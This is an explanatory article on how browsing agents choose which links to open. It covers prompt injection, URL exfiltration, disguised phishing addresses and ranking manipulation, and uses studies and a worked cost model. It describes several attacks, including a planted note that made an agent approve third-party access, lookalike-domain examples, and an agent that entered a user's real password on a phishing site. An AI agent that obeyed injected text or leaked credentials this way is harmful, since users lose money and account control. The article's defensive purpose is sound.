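# How browsing agents should decide which links and pages to open

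## What happens when a browsing agent opens a page

A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user, through a browser or a simpler tool that only fetches pages. Some agents search and summarise. Others, such as ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, click buttons, fill in forms and pay for things. The model runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that shows the model each page, carries out the actions it picks and enforces the developer's limits.

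Nearly everything a browsing agent reads comes from strangers. Most of it is harmless, and an agent that treated every link as dangerous would be useless. A few pages are hostile, meaning someone built or altered them to harm the user. The agent often has to decide whether to open a page before it has much evidence of whether the page is hostile.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose a dishwasher has stopped draining, and its owner asks an agent to find and order a replacement pump for less than 60 dollars. The owner's browser is logged in to an email account, a bank and two online shops.

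A browsing agent works in a loop. At each step, the harness converts the current page into a form the model can read, the model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the harness executes them in the browser (Hossen, 2026, *The Agent Clicks Approve*). The model works from its context, a running record of the developer's instructions, the user's request and what the agent has seen so far.

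On the first pass, the model writes a search query and the harness sends it to a search engine. The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. Much of the wording comes from the sites themselves, so text written by strangers reaches the model before it opens a page. Some harnesses also fetch previews of links automatically. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test agent that does this and found that instructions planted in a page's title or description could steer it.

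When the model picks a link, the browser sends a request to the server at that address. Websites commonly log the full address that each visitor requests, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. The request also includes any cookies the site has set, which are small records that can include proof that the user has signed in.

The server may reply with the page or with a redirect, which sends the browser to a different address. Browsers normally follow redirects automatically. A link to a shop's page for a pump might first go through an advertising company's server, and each redirect sends a new request to whoever runs the next server. Unless the harness records the redirects, the model may receive only the last page.

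The page now enters the model's context. Kulikowski and More, in *Build agent-friendly websites*, list three main forms it can take: a screenshot, the page's HTML code, or the accessibility tree, which is a pared-down list of buttons, fields and labels that browsers provide for screen readers. Modern agents combine these forms. The model reads the price, the list of compatible dishwashers and the reviews, then chooses its next action, such as opening another listing or clicking "add to cart". Some agents stop at the checkout. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google's agent in Chrome tries to pause before a purchase and either get the user's permission or let the user complete the last step.

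### Addresses and origins

Say the pump listing sits at `shop.example.com/pumps/drain?model=D40`. The address divides like this:

| Part | In the example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` (browsers often hide it) | The protocol for the connection; `https` encrypts it, `http` does not |
| Subdomain | `shop` | A label that the domain's owner adds at will |
| Registered domain | `example.com` | The name that a person or company registered |
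| Path | `/pumps/drain` | Usually, which page on the server |
| Parameters | `model=D40` | Extra data for the server, after the question mark |

The registered domain is the most important part of a URL for deciding whom to trust. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* warns that the site completely controls the subdomain, path and parameters and can use them to mislead. For example, the owner of `example.net` can set up `example.com.example.net`, and anyone reading from left to right sees `example.com` first. Identifying the registered domain takes care. Unrelated people run `project.github.io` and other subdomains of the hosting service `github.io`, and no formula separates such cases from ordinary subdomains. Browsers therefore rely on a maintained catalogue, the Public Suffix List, which web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains with worked examples.

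Browsers use a stricter unit, the origin, to tell one site from another. An origin combines the scheme, the host (subdomain and registered domain together) and the port, a number that identifies a service on the server and that browsers fill in by default. Two addresses share an origin only if all three match. Pages under `https://shop.example.com` share an origin, but changing `https` to `http`, dropping `shop`, or switching to port 8080 produces a different one.

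The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one site's scripts (the small programs that pages run) from reading another site's data. It lets people visit dubious websites without losing the money in their bank accounts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the standard example of a user who has a bank's page open in one tab and an attacker's page in another. The attacker's page can neither read nor change what the bank's page shows.

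The same-origin policy offers limited protection. It restricts reading data from other origins far more than sending requests to them. Barth (2011) notes in *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard on the subject, that if a browser blocked requests to other origins, its users couldn't follow links to them. An origin can also contain content from many authors. Barth's example is a university that hosts all its students' pages under one host name. The same is true of an honest shop that publishes customer reviews, since its address doesn't show who wrote each review.

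An agent also gets around the same-origin policy in ordinary use. It reads a page on one origin, keeps the contents in its history, and can then type them into a page on another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no attacker. A page embeds a frame from a different site, the user asks the agent to summarise the page into a text box, and the agent copies the frame's private contents into a site that had no right to them. The browser doesn't block this because no script broke the policy.

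### Four harms

The mildest harm is wasted effort or false information, and it can happen without anyone intending damage. A snippet may describe the right pump when the page sells a different one, or a review site may have made up its compatibility table. The bad snippet only wastes a visit, but the agent may copy a false claim from the page directly into its answer or base an order on it.

Fraud is different because somebody profits from the falsehood. A fraudulent shop takes the money and sends nothing, or copies a real shop's sign-in page to collect passwords. The page doesn't need to contain any text addressed to AI. The agent does what the user asked, but on the wrong site, and the loss occurs at the action step, when the agent enters the card number.

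Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. The term dates from 2022, when most work assumed that a user would type the injected text into the chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first description of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the text where a model is likely to retrieve it. Greshake and colleagues tested this on the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page that the user could not see steered the model. They compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running code from an unknown source, and listed data theft and fraud among the possible consequences.

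Prompt injection works because a language model doesn't separate commands from data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from everything in its context, where the user's request and a stranger's review are both just text. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, but developers learned to fix it by passing commands and data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues from this difference that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. The argument is based on how models are built, so it doesn't establish how often any particular attack succeeds.

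A prompt injection can enter the agent's context through the list of search results, the first outside text it reads, and cause harm when the agent next acts. Legitimate sites can also carry injections. Parker lists embedded third-party frames and user reviews as sources, alongside malicious sites.

A deceived agent can be hard to distinguish from a hijacked one. In Hossen's experiments, a user asked only for a summary of a page. A note on that page presented an access approval as an unfinished step in the work, and the agent approved a third party's access to the user's account. The note contained no instruction to abandon the task. The distinction still matters, because checking whether a seller is genuine doesn't protect against a planted comment on a genuine seller's page.

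The fourth harm, URL exfiltration, can happen without the agent reading the page it requests. It means leaking private data by placing it in a web address that the agent then requests. The part of the address that held `model=D40` could instead hold the user's email address, and the data has leaked once the request reaches the server. OpenAI points out that this can happen in the background, for instance when the harness loads an image, so the user may not notice. An attacker can cause the leak by injection, using text on one page to prompt a request to another server. An agent can also leak data through carelessness, for instance by putting the owner's home address into a search query that only needed the name of a pump.

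### What a signed-in browser adds

An agent with no accounts and nothing private in its context can do limited damage, such as recommending the wrong product. An agent working in the user's browser can do more, because websites treat every request it sends as the user's. *Mind the Web* (2025) explains that agents running as browser extensions inherit the user's active sessions and, although they cannot read the stored password database, can use the browser's autofill to log in to other sites. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits warns that without proper isolation, an attacker who exploits the agent can compromise anything the browser can reach.

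Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In the original case, described by the programmer Norm Hardy, a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file and let its callers name the output file. When a caller who lacked that permission named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. A browsing agent similarly uses the permissions of the user's session to act on a target supplied by the page. The receiving site gets a valid session and a properly completed form.

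Taking the accounts away would remove most of this danger, and with it the agent's ability to order the pump.

### Why human habits do not transfer

A person can look at an unfamiliar page fairly safely and close the tab if something seems wrong. Someone who reads "approve this request" in a customer review does not confuse the reviewer with their employer. When an agent reads a page, the stranger's words go next to the user's in its context, which Lan and colleagues call context flattening. Opening a page to judge whether it is safe therefore exposes the agent to the text it is supposed to assess.

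The agent may also be reading a different page from the one a person would see. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested eight set-ups, made up of seven browsers with built-in agents, one of them in two modes. All eight read text outside the visible part of the page. Only ChatGPT Atlas, in both its modes, and Claude for Chrome read elements that the page had hidden. All eight could also load pages personalised to the user. A user who checks the same page afterwards may find nothing odd.

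An agent can also open many more pages than a person. Someone shopping for a pump might open four, while an agent comparing prices can open fifty in a few minutes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one page in a thousand is hostile and that each visit is independent. The chance of opening at least one hostile page is then 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4 per cent, for the person and 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, for the agent. An agent may therefore need to take more care with each page than someone who opens only a few.

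### The options at each link

Opening the link is usually the right choice, but the harness can still limit which pages the agent may open. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for example, accepts only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned, so the model cannot make up its own. Anthropic says some risk of leaks remains.

The agent can also read the page in isolation. The harness might load it without the user's cookies, or give it to a second model that has no tools or private data and returns only the price and part number. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Isolation limits the harm a takeover can do, but it doesn't protect against a false price. The request also still goes out, so the address has to be free of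 private data.

An agent can easily find another seller when thirty shops stock the pump. But a discontinued model may have only one seller, with an ugly website and an unfamiliar name, and an agent that avoids that site will fail its task.

Asking the user makes sense when the user knows something the agent does not, such as whether they have bought from this shop before, or when the next step is hard to undo. Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. But OpenAI cautions that frequent warnings about harmless links train people to click through without thinking, and asking does not protect users who approve everything.

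The last option is to decline. If the only remaining seller wants the owner's bank password, the agent should stop and explain why. If the seller merely has a strange-looking web address, declining leaves the dishwasher unrepaired and may be another false alarm.

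## Deciding whether a page is worth opening

At each link, the agent can open the page, ask the user or decline. The best choice depends on how likely the page is to do harm, how much the harm would cost, and how useful the page would be if it were harmless. The rule below illustrates how to combine these quantities. Its dollar figures are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate every number.

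### A rule for opening, asking and declining

Let q be the chance that the page is harmful, B its benefit if it is harmless, and L the loss if it is harmful. Let a be the loss from the interruption and delay when the agent asks the user, and assume for now that the user always answers correctly.

| Action | Harmless page | Harmful page | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | B | −L | (1 − q)B − qL |
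| Ask | B − a | −a | (1 − q)B − a |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opening and asking both yield (1 − q)B, so opening is better than asking when qL is less than a, or q is below a/L. Asking is better than declining when (1 − q)B is more than a, or q is below 1 − a/B. The agent should therefore open the page when q is below a/L, ask when q is between a/L and 1 − a/B, and decline when q is above 1 − a/B.

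Suppose the right page about the dishwasher pump is worth $1 to the owner and an interruption costs 20 cents. The browser is signed in to a bank, so a harmful page could cost $500. The agent should open the page without asking only if q, the probability that the page is harmful, is below 0.20/500, or 0.0004. It should ask if q is between 0.0004 and 0.8. An agent with no accounts might lose only $2, mostly in wasted time, so its threshold for opening is 0.20/2, or 0.1. If one page in a thousand is harmful, the signed-in agent should ask, since asking is worth about 80 cents on average and opening about 50. The agent without accounts should open the page.

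Running the agent in a sandbox is attractive because lowering L from $500 to $2 makes the threshold 250 times more generous, even if the agent gets no better at spotting bad pages. If the cost of asking, a, exceeds BL/(B + L), asking is never the best choice, and the agent should open the page when q is below B/(B + L) and decline otherwise. For the agent without accounts, that limit is about 67 cents per question.

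Asking a person about an uncertain page is a version of the reject option in pattern recognition, where a classifier may abstain on uncertain cases and perhaps pass them to a person. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* recounts that Chow proposed a form of this in 1970 that minimises the expected loss from both mistakes and abstentions. A browsing agent can make two mistakes of very different sizes: opening a harmful page loses L, and declining a harmless one gives up B. If q is the probability that the page is harmful and a is the loss from asking, the agent should ask when qL and (1 − q)B are both greater than a.

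### Where the rule fails

The main problem is that q is unknown. To be 95 per cent confident that q is below 0.0004 for some type of page, a developer would need to check about 7,500 independent examples without finding a harmful one. For a threshold of 0.1, 29 would be enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

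For the signed-in agent, underestimating q is also worse than overestimating it. If the true q is 0.002 and the agent believes it is 0.0002, it opens the page and loses about 80 cents more on average than if it had asked. The opposite error makes it ask needlessly, which costs 10 cents. An unsure agent should therefore lean towards asking, even though most of its questions will then be about harmless pages.

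Attackers also adapt to whatever the agent looks for. If agents trust pages with many good reviews, fraudulent shops will acquire good reviews, and q will rise for those pages. A high apparent B can also be a warning. A shop that sells a $50 pump for $15 looks like the most useful result on the list, but it may also be the most likely to be fraudulent.

Declining to open a page has zero value only when the agent has nothing else to try. Suppose a second shop's page is certainly safe and worth 90 cents. The first page can then add at most 10 cents, so a question that costs 20 cents is never worth asking, and the page is worth opening only if q is below about 0.0002. The agent should therefore skip a doubtful link without asking when it has thirty shops to choose from, but use the original thresholds when there is only one seller.

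Finally, the rule is very sensitive to user mistakes. If the user wrongly approves a fraction e of harmful pages, asking is worth (1 − q)B − qeL − a. The signed-in agent should decline when q exceeds 0.8 if the user makes no mistakes, about 0.016 if the user misses one harmful page in ten, and about 0.003 if the user misses half. If the user approves everything, asking is always worse than opening, because it leads to the same losses and also interrupts the user. Frequent questions probably increase e, as OpenAI's caution about warnings implies.

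### Information foraging

Researchers studied how people choose among links long before browsing agents existed. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) applied models of how animals find food to people looking for information. Its patch models cover how to divide time among places where information clusters, such as a website or a list of results, and its diet models cover which items to pursue. Information scent is what a person can tell about a distant source from cues close at hand, such as the wording of a link. *Information Farming* (2026) quotes Pirolli and Card as saying that adaptive systems should "maximize gains of valuable information per unit cost".

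In the rule above, scent is the evidence for B. The diet models lead to the same conclusion as the example of the thirty shops. An animal that can quickly find good prey should ignore poor prey, however much of it there is.

Some developers now build these ideas into agents. *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) applies foraging theory to training models that search, and treats each new query as a revised judgement of where the scent is strongest. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a web agent that weighs its chance of success against the time an action takes, and penalises returning to an address that has already been a dead end.

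Instead of opening a link, an agent can search again. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) treats search as a repeated choice between reading the next document in an existing list and creating a new list, for instance with a new query. One simple policy it describes is to keep reading a list as long as it yields relevant documents, and to fetch a new list only when all the current ones have failed.

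These models leave out most of L. Foraging theory accounts for time and mental effort, and Huo and colleagues assign every document the same unit of effort. An agent that relied only on such a model would treat a page that empties a bank account the same as a useless page.

### The order of the results

Before opening a page, the agent has to guess B from the search result, including its rank. Rank is a reasonable cue because search engines try to put the best pages first, but an agent may overrate the first result.

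*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) reports tests of ten models in 1,000 synthetic search worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events. In the test of result order, the first page of results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the right and wrong documents changed. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine models, by 7.6 (GLM-5) to 66 (MiniMax M2.5) percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to establish the direction of the effect.

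The order effect almost disappeared when the researchers put the full text of the evidence in the prompt, so the models had nothing to search for. Only Qwen3-Next still showed a detectable difference, of 7.5 points.

The search test gave agents unusually balanced evidence. Each agent had three tool calls, and each search or opened document used one. An agent that searched once and opened both conflicting documents had no calls left and one document supporting each answer. It could not find out that the full collection supported the right answer by three documents to two. The results therefore show how order affects an agent's answer when the evidence is nearly tied, which is a weaker finding than a general preference for whatever comes first. Several models often gave no definite answer. GLM-5, which showed the smallest effect of order, gave none in 89 per cent of trials.

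Opening the document that supported the right answer did not always stop a model from giving the wrong one. When the wrong document came first, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials but still gave the wrong answer in 69 per cent of those 193. Claude Opus 5 opened it in only 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it gave the wrong answer in 43 per cent of the other 142. Because the models chose whether to open the document, we can't tell from these figures how much reading it affected their answers.

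A user's mistaken belief can skew the search before any results appear. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models with usable results, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable drop. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name in 79 per cent of its queries, up from 14 per cent without the suggestion, so the keyword search returned pages containing that name.

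Xiao and Yu then told some of the affected models to look for evidence against their leading answer. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, though it opened hardly any more contrary evidence. MiniMax opened contrary evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. These were exploratory tests on a few models, but they suggest that telling an agent to read more does not reliably fix the problem.

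Agents can also keep following an unproductive path for too long. After a history of ten steps towards a dead end, Qwen3-Next changed direction in 23.5 per cent of trials, compared with 87 per cent after a neutral history of the same length. Seven other models showed the same effect, with drops of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax showed none.

An October 2026 experiment found much less sensitivity to position. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose four songs from a randomly ordered list of 48 titles. Most models chose about equally often from every part of the list. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early positions, but far less than people did in an earlier study with a similar list.

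Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Next. In the search worlds, order changed their rates of wrong answers by 21.3, 16.5 and 34.5 points respectively. Since these models were in both studies, the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. The song test had no search, no budget for opening pages and no correct answer, and the model saw every title at once.

The models in the song experiment did respond strongly to popularity. Their choices changed when Hashemi and colleagues showed them how many earlier agents had recommended each song. An agent shopping for a pump might therefore be swayed more by a high number of reviews than by a place at the top of the list.

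*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) helps to reconcile the other two studies. Selvam and Ghosh recorded GPT-5.4 answering everyday questions with web search. The model cited 85.1 per cent of the documents that ranked first when they initially appeared and 42.8 per cent of those that ranked fifth. Better pages tend to rank higher, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of position alone. When the researchers swapped the positions of two documents that supported the same fact and had the model rewrite its answer, moving a document up raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points. In a second set of cases, the effect was zero.

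GPT-5.4 had long extracts of the pages and the paired documents agreed, so citing either one carried little risk. Together, the three studies suggest that order matters most when an agent must choose what to open and the pages contradict each other. No single experiment has varied both conditions, so this is still a guess.

### The pull of a familiar site

The site a search result comes from can influence a model's choice more than what the result offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models real search results for 4,822 requests about shopping, hotels and academic papers. They rotated each list so that every item appeared once in each position, and compared items that met the same requirements. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, and ten preferred Booking.com,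 while half avoided Expedia, which sells much the same thing.

In the next comparison, one item in each pair met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse item a median of 68 per cent of the time. The median was 2 per cent when the sites were swapped and 19 per cent when both sites were neutral.

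Some of this may be sensible, since a well-known shop may be likelier to deliver the pump, and the study's judgments of items used only titles and snippets, which wouldn't show that. But when Song and colleagues kept an item's title and content and changed only its apparent source, every model chose it more often under a preferred name. The preference weakened when they supplied details missing from the result, which suggests that models use a site's reputation in place of missing information. A fraudster who could make a page appear to come from a favoured site might gain the same advantage.

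*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in traces of real use. Agents cited between 1.7 and 34.0 per cent of the results they received, depending on the platform, and the cited pages tended to come from domains that placed higher in the Tranco website ranking than the results as a whole. This comparison can't show whether agents cited those pages because of the site's name or the quality of the page.

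### Pages written to be chosen

Site owners can also make a page seem more useful without improving it. They do this to people with clickbait, which *Clickbait detection* (2026) defines as content designed to entice readers to click a link while offering little of substance in return.

Few studies, if any, have directly tested whether browsing agents fall for clickbait headlines. Researchers have mostly used language models to detect clickbait. In *Click it or Leave it* (2026), for instance, a model labels headlines as clickbait or not. A model that does this well might still open the same headlines while working on a task that doesn't ask it to judge them.

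The closest evidence concerns advertising. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested agents on a copy of an Austrian news site filled with advertisements. The agents ignored purely visual calls to action and clicked banners only when they had readable button labels or text. They also never scrolled beyond two screens. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents without good ad detection clicked deceptive pop-ups 86 per cent of the time. Both findings involve older models and advertisements on a page the agent has already opened, so they are weak evidence of how agents respond to headlines in a list of results.

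Models can favor a page because of its formatting, without any attempt to manipulate them. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote pages either as continuous prose or with headings, lists and tables, keeping the facts the same. The structured versions received an average of half a citation more per answer, but it was unclear whether they were more likely to be cited at all.

*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) trained a small language model to rewrite search snippets so that a larger model would select them. The method worked against GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, but training succeeded only when the rewriter could see the competing snippets as well as its own. The selecting model apparently compared snippets with each other rather than against a fixed standard. The method failed against GPT-5 mini, probably because that model gave more weight to the URL.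 Site owners would also have less control than Smirnov did, since search engines decide which text to show as the snippet.

The largest effects come from product listings. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) took the last of ten Amazon results, added text to its description and asked a model to rank all ten. Some of the added text imitated a shopper's reasoning and some a customer review. With the best version, the product came first 80.3 per cent of the time and reached the top five 91.4 per cent of the time. Without the added text, it never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order.

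Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, all of which newer models have since replaced, and they promoted only one product at a time. If preferences are as comparative as Smirnov found, some of the advantage should disappear once every seller optimises its description, and a buyer comparing ten pumps would have no better idea of which one fits.

### Bad pages among good ones

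An agent that opens a bad page may still recognise it as bad and ignore it. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often that happens. The researchers first sampled 8,933 top search results for ordinary queries and found that 380 of them (4.3 per cent) came from content farms or similar low-credibility sites. This share is not an estimate of q, because most content farms only waste a visit. But an unreliable page can do serious harm. The paper cites a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from one.

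For the main test, the researchers wrote 300 harmless user requests and had a model generate an unreliable web page for each one. Some pages contained false information, biased material or covert advertising. Others contained prompt injections or material meant to produce a harmful answer. They added the page to the end of a list of real search results, with the page text included, and checked whether the agent's answer showed the intended harm. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which it did.

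That rate varied widely across the 17 models and three types of harness. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 90.5 per cent when the harness ran the user's question as a search and passed on the results. It dropped to 77.8 per cent when the model could run its own searches, and to 57.4 per cent in a "deep research" harness that splits a question into several queries and reviews what it finds. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches, had a rate of 4.6 per cent. False information did the most damage overall. GPT-5 resisted every prompt injection when it ran its own searches but still fell for other kinds of bad page.

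These rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in daily use, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already failed, and every trial contained a bad page. On the other hand, they used only one bad page per request and didn't try to make it persuasive. They ran the tests in late 2025, so the list includes none of the current leading models.

A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites barely helped. Screening the results first with GPT-4.1 mini cut the attack success rate by roughly half, although the filter caught only 44.2 per cent of the bad pages. The same model could identify some bad pages when asked only to do that, but often relied on them when answering the question. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. It is a reason to doubt that good scores on clickbait detection would carry over to browsing. Users may not notice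 the problem either. Among agents that ran their own searches, a model grading how helpful the answers seemed gave slightly higher marks when a bad page was present.

Attacks on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded less often when the harness forced it to search more. The success rate was 49.9 per cent when the model had to run three searches and 36.7 per cent when it had to run nine. When it could choose how many to run, it tended to stop early, and the rate stayed at about 74 per cent however many the harness allowed. For an agent signed in to a bank, though, each extra page it opens to check a claim adds another chance of a $500 loss.

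## Judging a link by its address

An agent can see a link's address before it opens the page, and the site's owner has less control over the address than over the title or snippet. Only the owner of `example.com`, someone the owner has given access, or someone who got in without permission can put a page there. The owner chooses the subdomain, path and parameters, so those parts don't reliably show who published the page.

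Suppose a well-known shop trades at `example.com` and a fraudster has registered `example.net`. All four of these addresses lead to the fraudster's server:

| Address | What the fraudster added |
|---|---|
| `official-pump-shop.example.net` | A reassuring phrase in the subdomain |
| `example.net/trusted-dishwasher-parts` | A reassuring phrase in the path |
| `example.com.example.net/pumps` | The famous name in the subdomain |
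| `example.net/pumps?shop=example.com` | The famous name in the parameters |

Ordinary software can use the Public Suffix List to pick out `example.net` every time, so the harness doesn't have to leave this job to the model. The harness could show the model only the registered domain.

The registered domain alone doesn't show whether a site is trustworthy. `example-outlet.com` could be the famous shop's clearance site or a fraudster's copy, and a fraudulent shop can use `https` too. The address also doesn't show whether someone has hacked the site or whether the server will redirect the browser elsewhere.

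### How models respond to disguised addresses

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models fall for these disguises. It sorts real malicious domains from public lists into seven kinds: phishing (imitating a trusted site to collect passwords or card details), malware, fraud, hacked sites, information theft, remote control and malicious advertising. It also uses ten everyday scenarios, such as tracking a package, ordering food and checking the weather.

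For each scenario, the researchers wrote three disguises by hand, one each for the subdomain, path and parameters. They used GPT-4o to produce variations and kept 15 per scenario. The full benchmark contains 61,845 disguised addresses. In the main tests, each of 12 models judged 315 addresses per scenario five times.

The model received a short message recommending the link, along with instructions to assess the risk. An attack succeeded if the model's reply accepted the address. Averaged over the scenarios, the success rate ranged from 32.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4o accepted about 38 per cent of the addresses and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 90 per cent.

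Reassuring phrases had an average success rate of 71.5 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for famous names. Kong and colleagues suggest that models have seen the real addresses of famous sites in training and sometimes notice when the name is in the wrong place.

The success rate was highest in the weather scenario, at 82.9 per cent, and lower in food delivery and package tracking. The researchers think models are more careful when a task involves money or personal details. But each scenario also had its own message and disguises, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

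Models accepted addresses more often when the subdomain had 20 characters or fewer. Beyond that length there was no clear trend, and the length of the path or parameters made no difference. The top-level domain (the last part of the name, such as `.com`) did seem to matter. Models accepted addresses ending in `.link`, `.art` and `.dev` more often than those ending in `.com` or `.net`. Kong and colleagues attribute this to models trusting familiar endings, and warn that attackers could benefit from using them, but in their own results models accepted the familiar endings less often. The main tests used only 21 malicious sites, so a few unusual domains could have produced the pattern.

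These success rates don't show how often a current agent would open a malicious link, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 2 are older models. Newer models aren't always safer, though. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of web fraud against coding agents, reports a success rate of 67.9 per cent against GLM-5.3-Flash and only 25.0 per cent against an older model.

Kong and colleagues also tuned the disguises to the models they tested. When a model accepted less than 10 per cent of the addresses in a scenario, another model rewrote the disguises for up to ten rounds. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average acceptance rate from 14.1 to 32.9 per cent. The higher figure is a reasonable guide to what an adaptive attacker could achieve with private access to the model, but it overstates the danger from untuned addresses.

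The messages also vouched for the links, sometimes calling them official or trusted, so the address wasn't the only influence on the model. But a small comparison suggests the disguise still mattered. On Llama 3 8B, two attacks with disguised addresses succeeded in 60 and 75 per cent of 20 runs, while two that left the address unchanged succeeded in 15 and 20 per cent.

In the main tests, Kong and colleagues judged success from the model's text, without opening any links in a browser. In a separate check, they gave three disguised links to Browser Use, a popular web agent, running on Qwen-Plus, and it opened all three.

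### A filter and its false alarms

Kong and colleagues then built URLGuard, a small model that checks an address before the harness opens it. They started with Llama 2 7B, which accepted nearly every malicious address, and trained it in three steps:

1. They took the disguises from the shopping scenario and had a DeepSeek model write 140 variants, then collected 140 normal addresses.
2. They checked all 280 by hand and added a reason why each was malicious or harmless.
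3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed.

In the other nine scenarios, the average share of malicious addresses that the model accepted fell from about 98 per cent to 17 per cent. It accepted 5 per cent or less in six scenarios, but 61 per cent in the music scenario and 70 per cent in the weather one.

The researchers report no test of URLGuard on harmless addresses. A filter that rejected every address would have cut the acceptance rate by 98 points, more than URLGuard's 81. It is therefore unclear how much of URLGuard's drop came from learning to recognize malicious addresses and how much from rejecting more addresses in general. A developer would need to test it on a large set of harmless addresses, including long and odd-looking ones, before using it with an agent.

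Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) did include harmless addresses in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, and their results show why this matters. They gave three models 10,000 bare addresses, half of them phishing. The models classified 88 to 89 per cent correctly, and 90 to 94 per cent after seeing six labelled examples. The researchers then drew two samples of 1,000 addresses in which only 1 per cent were phishing. The counts below combine both samples and are calculated from the published averages for models without examples.

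| Model | Phishing addresses caught (of 20) | Harmless addresses flagged (of 1,980) | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 145 | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 214 | 8% |
| Grok 3 | 18 | 58 | 24% |

All three models caught most of the phishing addresses, but most of their warnings were false alarms because harmless addresses were 99 times as common as phishing ones. At the same error rates, an agent that checked fifty harmless links while shopping for a dishwasher pump would flag one or two of them using Grok 3 and about five using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

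Such a filter can still be useful. Suppose, as before, that one page in a thousand is hostile, and that Grok 3 catches 90 per cent of them. A link that passes the filter then has about a 0.0001 chance of being hostile. That is below the 0.0004 threshold, so the agent signed in to a bank can open the page without asking. A flagged link has about a 3 per cent chance of being hostile, so the agent should ask the user or pick another shop. Without the filter, it would have to ask about every link.

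However, the calculation uses only 20 phishing addresses and assumes that every hostile page has a suspicious address. A prompt injection in a customer review on a legitimate shop's site would pass the filter every time.

### Newer models during real tasks

A model that can judge an address correctly may not do so before it clicks. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) reports tests of eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 30 simulated workplace tasks in which the agents had email, a browser and a password vault.

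In one task, an email linked to a document at `acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud`. The registered domain is `com-docs.cloud`, but the address looks like a company's SharePoint site. Claude Opus 4.6 opened the link, submitted the user's real password, and only then warned that the address was a lookalike, explaining the trick accurately. The average safety score on this task was 13 per cent.

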